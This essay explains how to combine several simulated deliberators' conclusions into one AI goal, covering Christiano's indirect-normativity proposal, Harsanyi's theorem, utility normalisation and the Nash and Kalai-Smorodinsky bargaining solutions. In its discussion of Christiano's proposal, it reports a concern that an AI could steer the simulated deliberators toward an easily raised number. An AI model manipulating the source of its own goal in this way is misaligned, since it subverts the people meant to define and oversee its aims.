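# Rules for combining several simulated deliberations into one target

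## Why several simulated deliberations need a rule to combine them

Indirect normativity means specifying a goal by naming a process that would determine it, instead of writing the goal down. For example, a will might leave money to whatever cause the testator's daughter judges best in twenty years' time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) recommended this approach for choosing the goals of a very powerful AI system, because people may not know what they want, what is good for them or what is right. A goal written down today would contain today's mistakes, so he would leave part of the choice to something better at thinking.

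Several parties to an agreement can commit to whatever they would conclude after long, well-informed deliberation, and leave a computer to work out what that would be, instead of settling on a joint aim themselves. Each party then has a simulated deliberator, a computed model of that party reflecting under stated good conditions, whose conclusion stands for the party. If the deliberators reach different conclusions, the agreement needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that takes the parties' outputs and weights (the share of influence the agreement gives each party) and returns one choice or one goal. One candidate rule adds up the parties' scores. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, which come from bargaining theory, divide the gains from agreeing. A simulated parliament gives each party delegates in proportion to its weight, and a veto removes options before any comparison.

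### Christiano's 2012 proposal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out an early version in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). To his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

In the construction described in *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, researchers would collect high-resolution data about one real person and define a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that matches the data. They would then specify a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power, where the virtual person can think for as long as they like, run any program and copy themselves. The goal is whatever the virtual person finally reports.

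The AI only has to reason about what the program would probably output, and nobody has to run it, as participants pointed out in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. Partial knowledge of the output is still useful. If people can foresee that the deliberator would condemn torture, an AI that reasons as well as they do can foresee it too.

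One commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that last step. If the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data (a short code that identifies the data without revealing them) and an instruction to recover the data by brute force, it would still pick out the same person. People could still guess the verdict on torture, but an AI could not derive it from the definition. The reply was that the AI could borrow people's models of each other or ask them. The commenter did not see how asking would work when nobody can formalise "torture". A goal can therefore be precise but of little use when someone has to act on it, whether it depends on one deliberator or three.

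In Bostrom's version, the virtual person reports a value function, whereas in the discussion Christiano described the process as outputting a number that the AI tries to control. The number can guide the AI's behaviour because the people inside the hypothetical world have enough computing power to work out what the AI outside is doing and can set the number high or low in response. Another participant warned that this would give the AI a reason to steer the deliberators towards a number that is easy to raise. One suggested safeguard was that the initial program should neither take input from the AI nor run a copy of it, at least until the people inside know how to do so safely.

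The proposal starts with one person and permits more. Christiano expected the first person to build a pleasant place to work and then a community to work in it, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. A critic in the same discussion thought this far too hard for one person, who would have to organise a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, their own included, before having any help. The proposal has a more basic problem as an agreement between parties, because the first person decides who joins and how the community settles its disputes, and the process produces only one number. If that person is a model of party A, then B and C can take part only with A's permission and under A's rules.

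*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* predicts that the choice of brain will be extremely controversial for this reason. It mentions a possible solution, which is to simulate many brains, possibly all of them, and look for some sort of consensus. This is close to Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where the goal is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had grown up further together. The blog post gives no procedure to follow if the brains do not reach a consensus.

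### How much depends on convergence

Parties have two reasons to sign an agreement of this kind. They may distrust their present views, as Bostrom does. They may also find it cheaper than settling their dispute now, since each can hope that reflection will bring the others round. (If A expects B to come round to A's view, and B expects the reverse, both can sign happily, and at least one of them is wrong.)

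The aggregation rule matters only to the extent that the deliberators fail to converge. If they all favour the same available plan, that plan gives each of them the most it could get, so adding scores, multiplying gains and counting votes all select it. This holds even if they disagree about everything else.

Near-agreement also limits the damage a badly chosen rule can do. Suppose some plan gives each party at least 95 out of 100. A rule that maximises the weighted average must then choose a plan with an average of at least 95, so a party with a fifth of the weight cannot get less than 75, even if the others get 100. Without such a plan, the same rule could leave that party with nothing.

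Simulated deliberations may not converge on the same values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests that the outcome probably depends on decisions that look merely technical, such as how long the simulation runs and whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what grounds their empathy. The post also describes a more hopeful view, that the right values are so conspicuous that anyone with enough time will notice and move towards them, but it doesn't rely on this. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly worried that a person who has to build an environment from scratch could end up almost anywhere, depending on a few early choices.

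The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised the problem for a single person. According to LessWrong's entry on his work, he argued that nearly everyone has inconsistent values and therefore many possible extrapolations, which somebody must choose among or combine. He also described experiments in which a probabilistic reasoning system repaired its inconsistent beliefs step by step and seemed to end up far from where it began. These experiments are weak evidence about simulated people. They also concern drift from a starting point, and two parties could in principle drift to the same place.

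Selfishness is an obstacle that is harder to remove, because it can cause disagreement even when nobody makes a mistake. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal asked what would happen if people's real values turned out to have a large selfish component, and feared that the simulated people would then make the AI serve them instead of the living people they model. Even if that problem were solved, two deliberators could agree on every fact and argument and still want different things, because each cares about their own welfare. Some divergence therefore looks likely when the parties deliberate about their own interests, though nobody knows how much.

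### Deliberators who talk and deliberators who do not

An agreement can put its deliberators in one simulated room, or run them separately and merge their outputs afterwards. Conversation can resolve disagreements that rest on a missing fact or an argument one side has never heard. But it can also give deliberators more or less influence than their agreed weights. A deliberator with 20% of the weight may persuade the other two, or two stubborn ones may wear down the third. If they still disagree when the conversation ends, they need an aggregation rule to reach a decision, just as they would if they had been run separately.

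Running the deliberations separately keeps the parties' weights intact, but it also preserves disagreements that an hour's conversation would have cleared up. Coherent Aggregated Volition, Goertzel's alternative to Yudkowsky's idea, goes further and merges people's present goals and beliefs without extrapolating them. It searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and similar to the sets people already hold. According to the LessWrong entry, the method of averaging is a free parameter, which Goertzel considers an advantage. But three parties with unequal weights would be arguing mostly about which method to use.

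A mixed arrangement is possible and probably better than either extreme. The deliberators exchange evidence and arguments, then each completes its own output alone, and the rule combines the outputs. In the parliament of delegates, by contrast, the bargaining itself is part of the rule.

### Three parties and five plans

One example is enough to compare the rules. Parties A, B and C have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their deliberators have finished without converging, and five plans are available.

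| Plan | Utility to A (weight 50%) | Utility to B (weight 30%) | Utility to C (weight 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's plan | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B's plan | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C's plan | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Two-party plan | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Three-party plan | 60 | 60 | 70 |

The parties make one choice that covers everything in the agreement. That choice may be a lottery, meaning a random draw among plans with stated probabilities. If they reach no agreement, each gets 0. The bargaining rules measure gains from this outcome, called the disagreement point.

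Utility is a number for how good an option is to one party, on a scale set by the gambles that party would accept. A's utility of 80 for the two-party plan means that A is indifferent between getting that plan for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A's own plan and a 20% chance of a plan worth 0 to A. The utility of a lottery is the average of its plans' utilities, weighted by probability, so a fair coin toss between A's plan and B's plan is worth 50 to A, 50 to B and 0 to C.

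The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of A's numbers, or adding 50 to each, would not change the preferences they describe. A's 80 and B's 80 may therefore represent different amounts of benefit, so utilities must be normalised, or put on one scale, before a rule adds them across parties. The table already uses a widely used normalisation, which sets each party's worst plan at 0 and its best at 100.

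The Pareto frontier is the set of options from which no party can gain unless another loses. The coin toss between A's plan and B's plan is not on it, because the three-party plan is better for everyone. All five plans in the table are on it, even when lotteries are included as options. The three-party plan, for example, has utilities that add up to 190, and no other plan's add up to more than 160, so no lottery can give one party more without giving another less. The advice to avoid waste therefore rules out some lotteries but none of the five plans. Moving from the two-party plan to the three-party plan lowers A's and B's utilities by 20 points each and raises C's by 70, so the parties need a further rule to determine whether they should make that move.

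### What the deliberators hand over

The table assumes that each deliberator produces a utility function, which assigns a number to every option. This is the most informative form of output. Utility functions can be combined in a weighted sum after normalisation, or used in both bargaining solutions if there is a disagreement point. Delegates can also bargain from them, and each function provides a ranking for use in a vote. The outcomes a party would veto can't be determined from its utility function unless the agreement also sets a threshold.

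Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* first defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it after idealised reflection, and then defines the utility of an action in the same way. Rating actions leaves the deliberators to work out each action's consequences. In an agreement between several parties, if the deliberators rate worlds, someone must supply one shared forecast of which plan leads to which world. If they rate actions, each party's scores also depend on its own forecast, so two parties with identical values can submit different scores.

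The single number in Christiano's 2012 proposal would work roughly like a utility function. An AI could estimate each party's number under each plan and then add or multiply the estimates. A shared range from 0 to 1, which one reader's summary of the proposal mentions, would not make the numbers comparable, because one deliberator might keep all its numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 while another used the whole range.

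A ranking contains less information. A's ranking would put its own plan first, the two-party plan second, the three-party plan third, and B's and C's plans tied for last. That is enough for most kinds of voting but not for a weighted sum or a bargaining solution, because the same ranking fits scores of 80 and 60 for the two compromises, or 99 and 5. Delegates could vote from a ranking, but they would not know how much to give up in a trade.

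A single verdict names one option and nothing else. It can feed a simple vote, or proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Asked for their favourites, A, B and C each name their own plan, and a draw by weight gives them expected utilities of 50, 30 and 20. Each would have done better under the three-party plan, which no verdict mentioned. (A different question might help. Asked what all three should do together, the deliberators might name a compromise, though not necessarily the same one.)

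The last form is a list of unacceptable outcomes. It is used for a lexical veto, which lets a party exclude an option before any weighing, however much the others would gain from it. If C lists every plan that gives it 0, C's plan and the three-party plan both remain. The list can't decide between them, so a veto has to be combined with another rule.

### Three tests for a rule

The first test is whether a rule responds to strength of preference. Suppose A's utility for the three-party plan fell from 60 to 5, but A still ranked the plans in the same order. A rule that uses only rankings would return the same answer, although that plan would now be far worse for A.

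The second concerns small minorities. C has a fifth of the weight, and A and B both prefer the two-party plan to the three-party plan. The two-party plan leaves C with nothing. A rule can fail by ignoring C, or through fanaticism, where a party with very little weight controls the result because it claims enormous stakes.

The third test is whether a party can manipulate the rule, getting a better result by making its output differ from what honest deliberation would have produced. This is in tension with the first test, since a rule that gives more to a party that cares more also gives more to a party that only appears to. If the parties never write their own outputs, simulation stops them from simply misreporting those outputs. But they can still try to influence the setup beforehand, including who serves as the model for the party, what the simulated surroundings are like and how long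 the deliberation lasts. A party could also alter its own views. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a LessWrong post, observed that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on the status games they are playing, and that some of those games may make people want to freeze their views against further reflection. If a party had done so before signing, no argument could move its simulated deliberator, and the other parties would have to do all the compromising.

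## Adding the parties' utilities with weights

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each party's utility for a plan by the party's weight, adds up the results and chooses the plan with the largest total. The two-party plan from the example scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 64. The three-party plan scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62, and the parties' own plans score 50, 30 and 20. The rule therefore chooses the two-party plan, which gives C nothing. Lotteries don't change this, because a lottery's score is the average of its plans' scores and can't exceed the best of them.

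The two-party plan wins by only two points. If A and B each valued it at 77 instead of 80, it would score 61.6 and the three-party plan would win. So the rule responds to strength of preference, but a slight change in how much A and B value a plan can move C's utility from 0 to 70.

Small changes in weight can do the same. Suppose C's weight is w, and A and B share the rest in their present ratio of 5 to 3. Under the three-party plan, A and B, whose combined weight is 1 − w, each get 20 points less than under the two-party plan, and C gets 70 more. The three-party plan therefore has the higher total when 70w is greater than 20(1 − w), which means when w is above 2/9, or about 22%. C gets 0 below that weight and 70 above it, until its weight passes 2/3 and its own plan wins. If the parties bargained over weights in advance, C would gain nothing by raising its weight from 5% to 20%, but would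 gain 70 points by raising it from 20% to 23%.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). His theorem starts from three assumptions:

- Each party's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The party can compare any two lotteries, its preferences don't run in circles or jump when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third never reverses its preference between them.
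- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If the group must also prefer any option that some party prefers and no party opposes, all the weights are positive. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake. Later authors supplied sound proofs, and Peitler and Schlag add their own.

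Two lotteries over the five plans, each with 22 tickets, illustrate the idea behind their proof. In one, 15 tickets lead to the two-party plan and 7 to C's plan. In the other, 6 lead to A's plan, 6 to B's plan and 10 to the three-party plan. Both lotteries are worth about 54.5 to A, 54.5 to B and 31.8 to C, so the group must be indifferent between them. Once the group has scored the other four plans, this indifference fixes its score for the two-party plan. Three weights and a constant can match any four scores, and the fifth then matches automatically.

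The proof also shows why the theorem does not determine the weights. The group could have started with almost any scores for those four plans, and some set of weights would have fitted them. According to the abstract of Harsanyi's paper, the amount of factual information available about the individuals determines whether the weights have an objective basis or depend on value judgments.

People who reject the conclusion usually reject the assumption about the group. Suppose two parties have equal weight, and one plan gives everything to the first party while another gives everything to the second. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin between the plans than to choose either outright. But a sum with equal weights rates the toss and both plans as equally good, and the axioms don't allow the group to prefer the toss to both plans. Preferring it to the first plan would require the group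 to prefer the second plan to the first, and preferring it to the second would require the opposite.

The theorem also requires the parties to agree on probabilities. Peitler and Schlag cite a result by Philippe Mongin that when people differ in both their probabilities and their tastes, a group cannot in general respect every unanimous preference and still maximise expected utility. So Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities no longer applies if the deliberators rate actions using their own forecasts.

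Even parties that reject his argument will find weighted sums hard to avoid. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that agents who cooperate but cannot communicate reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. Almost any efficient compromise therefore maximises some weighted sum, and the dispute is about which weights to use.

### Putting utilities on one scale

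Because the unit of C's utility is arbitrary, a weight of 20% has no effect of its own until someone fixes that unit. If all of C's numbers doubled, the three-party plan would score 76 and win. In fact, stretching C's scale by 15% is enough. (Adding a constant to all of C's numbers makes no difference, because every plan's total rises by the same amount.)

Much of the work on normalisation concerns moral uncertainty, where one person gives some credence to several moral theories. The theories correspond to the parties, and the credences to the weights. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) distinguish three things a normalisation might do: describe how strongly the parties really feel compared with each other, scale down a party with very strong preferences for the sake of fairness, or supply a common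 scale where no true comparison exists. They judge a normalisation by whether it gives equal say, meaning that theories with equal credence get equal influence. People can be treated unfairly, so the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory does not apply to an agreement between people.

The example already uses range normalisation, in which each party's scale runs from its worst option to its best. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended this method for moral theories as a principle of fair competition. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier objected to using it for people, because other scalings look just as fair. One alternative is to set each party's worst option at 0 and scale its utilities so that they add up to 1 across all the options, which gives every party the same gap between its worst option and its average.

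C's result depends entirely on which of these scalings is used. The table gives the weighted scores under six normalisations, with every party's worst plan set to 0 and each of the five plans counting equally. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| What the normalisation makes equal | Two-party plan | Three-party plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst (range) | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gap between best and average | 1.23 | 1.14 |
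| Gap between average and worst (Sen's alternative) | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Variance | 1.55 | 1.49 |
| Average distance from the median | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Average distance between two plans | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Only Sen's alternative selects the three-party plan. C's average utility across the five plans is 34, against 48 for A and B, so equalising the parties' gaps between average and worst utility scales up C's utilities the most.

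Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both scalings that use the gap to the average. A party that finds most options nearly ideal and a few disastrous should have the same say as a party with exactly the reverse pattern, because the two are mirror images, but each scaling favours one of them. Range normalisation treats this pair equally, but it depends only on each party's best and worst options. A party that sorts everything into acceptable and forbidden therefore has its whole range at stake whenever a choice crosses that line, while a party with a few extreme options and a crowded middle has little at stake in most choices.

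They tentatively favour variance normalisation. Variance is the average squared distance of a party's utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Normalising means dividing each party's utilities by their standard deviation, which is about 41.2 for A and B and 42.7 for C. This shrinks C's utilities slightly more than A's and B's, so the two-party plan keeps its lead, by about 1.55 to 1.49.

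MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give two arguments for variance normalisation. The first is geometric and treats each utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. A party that gives every option the same utility has no influence, so a party's influence is defined as the distance from its utility function to the nearest function of that kind. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. The second argument assumes complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided among the theories. Only variance normalisation then gives every theory the same gain, by its own standards, from a slight increase in its credence. Both arguments depend on how one defines influence, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that other assumptions lead to range normalisation or to one of the last two rows of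 the table.

Unlike range, variance depends on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose A's plan and B's plan each came in three versions that differed only in trivial details. The list would then have nine entries, and C would value seven of them at 0. C's standard deviation would fall to about 36 while A's and B's rose to about 45, and the three-party plan would win by 1.45 to 1.41. MacAskill and colleagues solve this problem by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged. That works, but the parties to an agreement would also have to agree on the sizes.

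### Available options or all conceivable ones

A normalisation can cover only the available options (the narrow version) or every option the parties could ever face (the broad version). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version because giving each decision its own scale can lead the rule to favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in three separate choices. A separate scale for each decision also can't reflect that a decision matters much more to one party than to another. The *Moral Uncertainty* book, which shares two authors with that paper, tentatively prefers the narrow version, mainly because people can use it without knowing where a plan ranks among all conceivable plans, which nobody knows.

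The inconsistency between decisions matters less when an agreement consists of one choice that covers everything. The narrow version then seems more practical, although its result depends heavily on which plans are on the list.

Peitler and Schlag derive both versions of range normalisation from Arrow's impossibility theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Peitler and Schlag strengthen three of them. The group must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it must prefer any option that some party prefers and no party opposes, and its ranking must stay the same if the parties swap preferences. The remaining two conditions restrict the information a rule may use:

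- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of the available options can't depend on what the parties think of unavailable ones.
- Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it: removing an option from the menu can't change the ranking of those that remain.

No rule satisfies all five, and Peitler and Schlag argue that the last two exclude information that matters. Their example against the first of these comes from the economist David Pearce and involves five kindergarten children. Four prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys and y gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure. A rule that uses only preferences between x and y treats this the same as a trivial disagreement. If the rule can also use preferences about unavailable options in which one of the other four dies, those preferences show that the extra toy is worth almost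 nothing to them. Their example against menu independence comes from Sen and involves someone who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two.

They weaken each condition by exempting options that extend the range of some party's utilities. An option is comparable to a set of others if every party is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set, though the lottery can differ between parties. In effect, no party thinks the option is better than the best member of the set or worse than the worst.

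If menu independence applies only when the removed options are comparable to those that remain, and the other four conditions apply in full, only one rule satisfies all five. It adds up the parties' utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1 over the available options. If instead the rule must ignore opinions about unavailable options only when those options are comparable to the rest, the only rule that qualifies is the same sum with utilities scaled over all possible options. Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n parties, which means ten for three parties.

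The central step in the proof uses options that are each best for one party and worst for the others, like the three parties' own plans in the example. If the parties count equally, the group has no reason to prefer one of these options to another, so the weights on the 0-to-1 scales must be equal. The theorems don't directly cover weights of 50, 30 and 20, but one could get the right weights by treating the agreement as having ten equal members, five with A's preferences, three with B's and two with C's.

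Variance normalisation violates these axioms because adding an option inside everyone's range changes the variances. This counts against variance normalisation if such an option shouldn't matter, and against the axioms if it should. The example with extra versions of A's and B's plans is a reason to think it shouldn't matter. However, range normalisation can't distinguish the party that sorts options into two groups from one that has the same extremes but rates many options in between, which is a reason to think it should.

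Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling utilities over the available options in bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve, and over all possible options in public policy. But their motivating example, the kindergarten case, counts against the bargaining rule. If x and y are the only available options, each child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins by 4 to 1 and the sick child dies.

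### Options that nobody would choose

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker who is undecided between two forms of utilitarianism, one counting all sentient animals and the other only humans. He has applications for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and the local eradication of a disease that mostly harms humans. A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. The last two columns give the range-normalised scores when he has equal credence in both theories.

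| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count | Score without the rat study | Score with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | not on the list | 0.00 |

The rat study is worse than disease eradication on both theories, so nobody would fund it. But adding it widens the first theory's range from 10 points to 70, which shrinks the normalised differences between the other proposals on that theory. Cash transfers then rank above disease eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the normalisation only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat study.

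That repair doesn't protect C, because C's own plan is on the Pareto frontier, even though its total is only 20 and neither A nor B wants it. If that plan were unavailable, the three-party plan would be C's best option and would count as 100 on C's scale instead of 70. The three-party plan's total would then rise to 68, beating the two-party plan's 64, and C would get 70 on its original scale instead of 0.

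According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on the same project, any normalisation that produces Pareto-optimal outcomes without making one party a dictator depends on irrelevant alternatives and gives some party a reason to lie.

### Small parties with enormous stakes

Without normalisation, a weighted sum is vulnerable to fanaticism. Suppose a fourth party has a weight of 0.01% and claims a utility of ten million for its own plan. That plan scores at least 1,000, so the other parties' preferences no longer matter.

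Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with the example of someone who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, 11 or 12 orders of magnitude more than the number of humans. Her credence in insect sentience is tiny but far above 10^-11, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving insect suffering. They don't think this is clearly a mistake, since a small chance of something terrible can be a good reason to act. In an agreement, however, the weights are meant to be shares of influence, and a party with 0.01% of the weight should not be able to decide everything.

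Range normalisation over the available plans fixes this case. The small party's best and worst plans then differ by at most 100 points on its own scale, and by at most 0.01 points in the total. To overturn the two-party plan's two-point lead, a new party would need about 2% of the weight, even if it rated the two competing plans at opposite ends of its scale.

The protection is much weaker when the range covers all conceivable options. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolute moral theory that forbids lying. She gives the other 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Lying and telling the truth differ by the full range of the absolutist scale, but saving her family covers only a tiny fraction of the utilitarian scale.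 The weighted sum is therefore higher for telling the truth, and this would hold even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist's influence, because a party that puts all its options at two extremes has a large variance, so its scale shrinks. But it sets no fixed limit on how much a small party can add to one option's score. Suppose there are 10,001 equally sized options and one party cares about only one of them. Its standard deviation is so small that, after normalisation, its favourite scores 100 units above every other option. With 1% of the weight, the party adds about one point to that option's score. That is as much as a party with half the weight can add to any option if it divides the options evenly into good and bad. This may be fair, since the small party has given up all influence over the choice among the other 10,000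 options, but the parties should know about it before they sign.

Normalisation also discards differences in how much is at stake. If a plan would save one party's life and mildly inconvenience another, and they have no other options, range normalisation counts both effects as 100 points. Treutlein thinks parties should not use normalisation to choose a compromise, because the result can leave some of them worse off than no compromise. The two-party plan gives C what it would get without an agreement. If C could get even 5 points alone, it would do better by refusing the agreement.

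### Whether sums favour extreme options

Newberry and Ord (2021) object in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that sums tend to select extreme options rather than compromises. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, options with equal totals lie on a straight line. Maximising the total means sliding that line towards higher totals until it touches only the last available option, which is usually at a corner of the set of options.

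The effect appears even with two parties. One plan is worth 100 to the first party and 0 to the second, another has these values reversed, and a compromise is worth 45 to each. No pair of weights selects the compromise, because it always scores 45, while one party always has at least half the weight and its own plan scores at least 50. If the compromise were worth 55 to each, it would win only when both weights were between 45% and 55%.

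The usual reply is that a party's utilities already include its dislike of extremes. A utility of 45 for the compromise means that the party would rather toss a coin between its best and worst plans than accept the compromise. If it feared the worst plan more, it would have rated the compromise higher, perhaps at 70, and the sum would select the compromise for a much wider range of weights. Giving the compromise a bonus would count the same fear twice.

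Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply similar reasoning to a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals and wants to split the money. A sum supports splitting if each extra pound spent on a cause does less good than the last. If each pound does as much good as the last, the sum is highest when all the money goes to one cause, or is the same however the money is split. They conclude that either the value isn't proportional to the money in such cases, or splitting is no better than giving it all to one cause.

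This reply is convincing about a party's attitude to its own risks, but it doesn't answer C's complaint. The two-party plan gives C 0 for certain, so C isn't taking a gamble. C's utilities include how much C minds getting 0, but the fact that the whole loss falls on one party would affect the sum only if A or B cared about it. They wouldn't have to care very much, since the three-party plan wins as soon as both value the two-party plan at less than 77.5.

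## The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory asks how to divide the gains from agreeing. A bargaining problem consists of all the combinations of utilities that the parties can reach together, lotteries included, and the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of those combinations. In the example each party gets 0 without an agreement, so a party's gain is the same as its utility. (With another disagreement point, both solutions below could give different results.)

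John Nash proposed the best-known solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash's solution chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published the main alternative in 1975. Their solution gives every party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that a bargaining rule can be used to predict what bargainers will do or to decide what an arbitrator should recommend. An agreement that instructs a computer to combine several conclusions uses the rule in the second way, so it matters less whether real negotiators would reach the same outcome.

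### The Nash solution with weights

When the parties have unequal weights, the rule raises each gain to the power of the party's weight before multiplying. In the example it maximises

(A's gain)^0.5 × (B's gain)^0.3 × (C's gain)^0.2.

The two-party plan scores 0 because C gains nothing, which makes the product zero. The three-party plan scores 61.9. The best option is a lottery with a 20% chance of the two-party plan and an 80% chance of the three-party plan, which scores 62.3. The lottery is worth 64 to A, 64 to B and 56 to C.

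The probability is 20% because the rule maximises a product, so what matters is the percentage change in each party's utility. Moving one more percentage point to the two-party plan would raise A's and B's utilities by 0.2 each, or about 0.31% of 64, and lower C's by 0.7, or 1.25% of 56. A and B together have 80% of the weight and C has 20%, so the weighted gain and loss are both 0.25%. Beyond that point, C's loss would outweigh the others' gain. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, the rule is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, so each additional point of utility counts for less the more a party already has.

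This removes the sudden jumps of the weighted sum. If C's weight is w and A and B share the rest in their present ratio, the two-party plan has probability 1 − 4w and C's utility is 70 × 4w = 280w. This holds until w reaches 1/4, when the three-party plan becomes certain. C's utility then stays at 70 until w passes 0.7, when C's own plan enters the lottery.

| C's weight | C's utility under the weighted sum | C's utility under weighted Nash |
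|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 14 |
| 20% | 0 | 56 |
| 23% | 70 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |

The result also changes smoothly with the utilities. If A and B valued the two-party plan at 77 instead of 80, its probability would fall from 20% to about 9%, and C's expected utility would rise from 56 to about 63. Under the weighted sum, the same change would raise C's utility from 0 to 70.

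The Nash solution also guarantees small parties a minimum. Suppose C's own plan replaced the Nash lottery with a very small probability. The other parties would lose at most that fraction of their gains. If C had less than 20 points, its percentage gain would outweigh their losses even at a weight of 20%, so the Nash solution must already give C at least 20. In general, when each party's gains start from 0, no party gets less than its weight times its greatest possible gain. In the example these minimums are 50, 30 and 20, which equal the parties' utilities at the random dictator point, the lottery in which each party's favourite plan has a probability equal to the party's weight.

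A party with a tiny weight gets no more than this minimum, however much utility it claims, if its plan is worthless to everyone else and every other plan is worthless to it. The fourth party from the previous section, with a weight of 0.01% and a claimed utility of ten million, would get its plan with a probability of 0.01%.

### Why scales and copies don't matter

If all of C's utilities doubled, every option's product would be multiplied by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the same option would still have the largest product. Adding 50 to all of C's utilities, including its utility from disagreement, would leave its gains unchanged. The weighted Nash solution therefore needs no normalisation. The parties don't have to choose between normalising by range and by variance, but they do have to agree on a disagreement point.

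Splitting a party into copies changes nothing either, as long as the copies share its weight. If C became two identical parties with 10% each, the product would include C's gain to the power 0.1 twice, which equals C's gain to the power 0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as an advantage for moral uncertainty, where it is often arbitrary whether two similar views are one theory or two. In an agreement, a family or company can't gain influence by registering as several parties if its total weight stays fixed. Under an unweighted product, each additional copy would increase its influence.

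### Equal fractions of the greatest possible gain

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most that each party could gain from any option that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. In the example this is 100 for everyone, because each party's own plan gives the others exactly 0. The rule then raises all three utilities together, as equal fractions of 100, until no feasible option gives more. The result is a lottery with a one-in-nine chance of the two-party plan and an eight-in-nine chance of the three-party plan, worth about 62.2 to each party. The utilities do not need a common scale, because a fraction of a party's own greatest gain has no unit.

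The standard version has no weights, so it should be compared with an unweighted product. The unweighted product selects the three-party plan with certainty, giving utilities of 60, 60 and 70. The two rules therefore nearly agree here, and most of the difference between 56 and 62.2 for C comes from the weights.

But an agreement between parties with unequal weights can't simply ignore the weights. Suppose the fourth party joined, with its weight of 0.01% and a plan worth nothing to anyone else. The unweighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give that plan a probability of about 38%, and every party would get about 38% of its greatest gain. The fourth party wouldn't need to claim enormous stakes to get this result.

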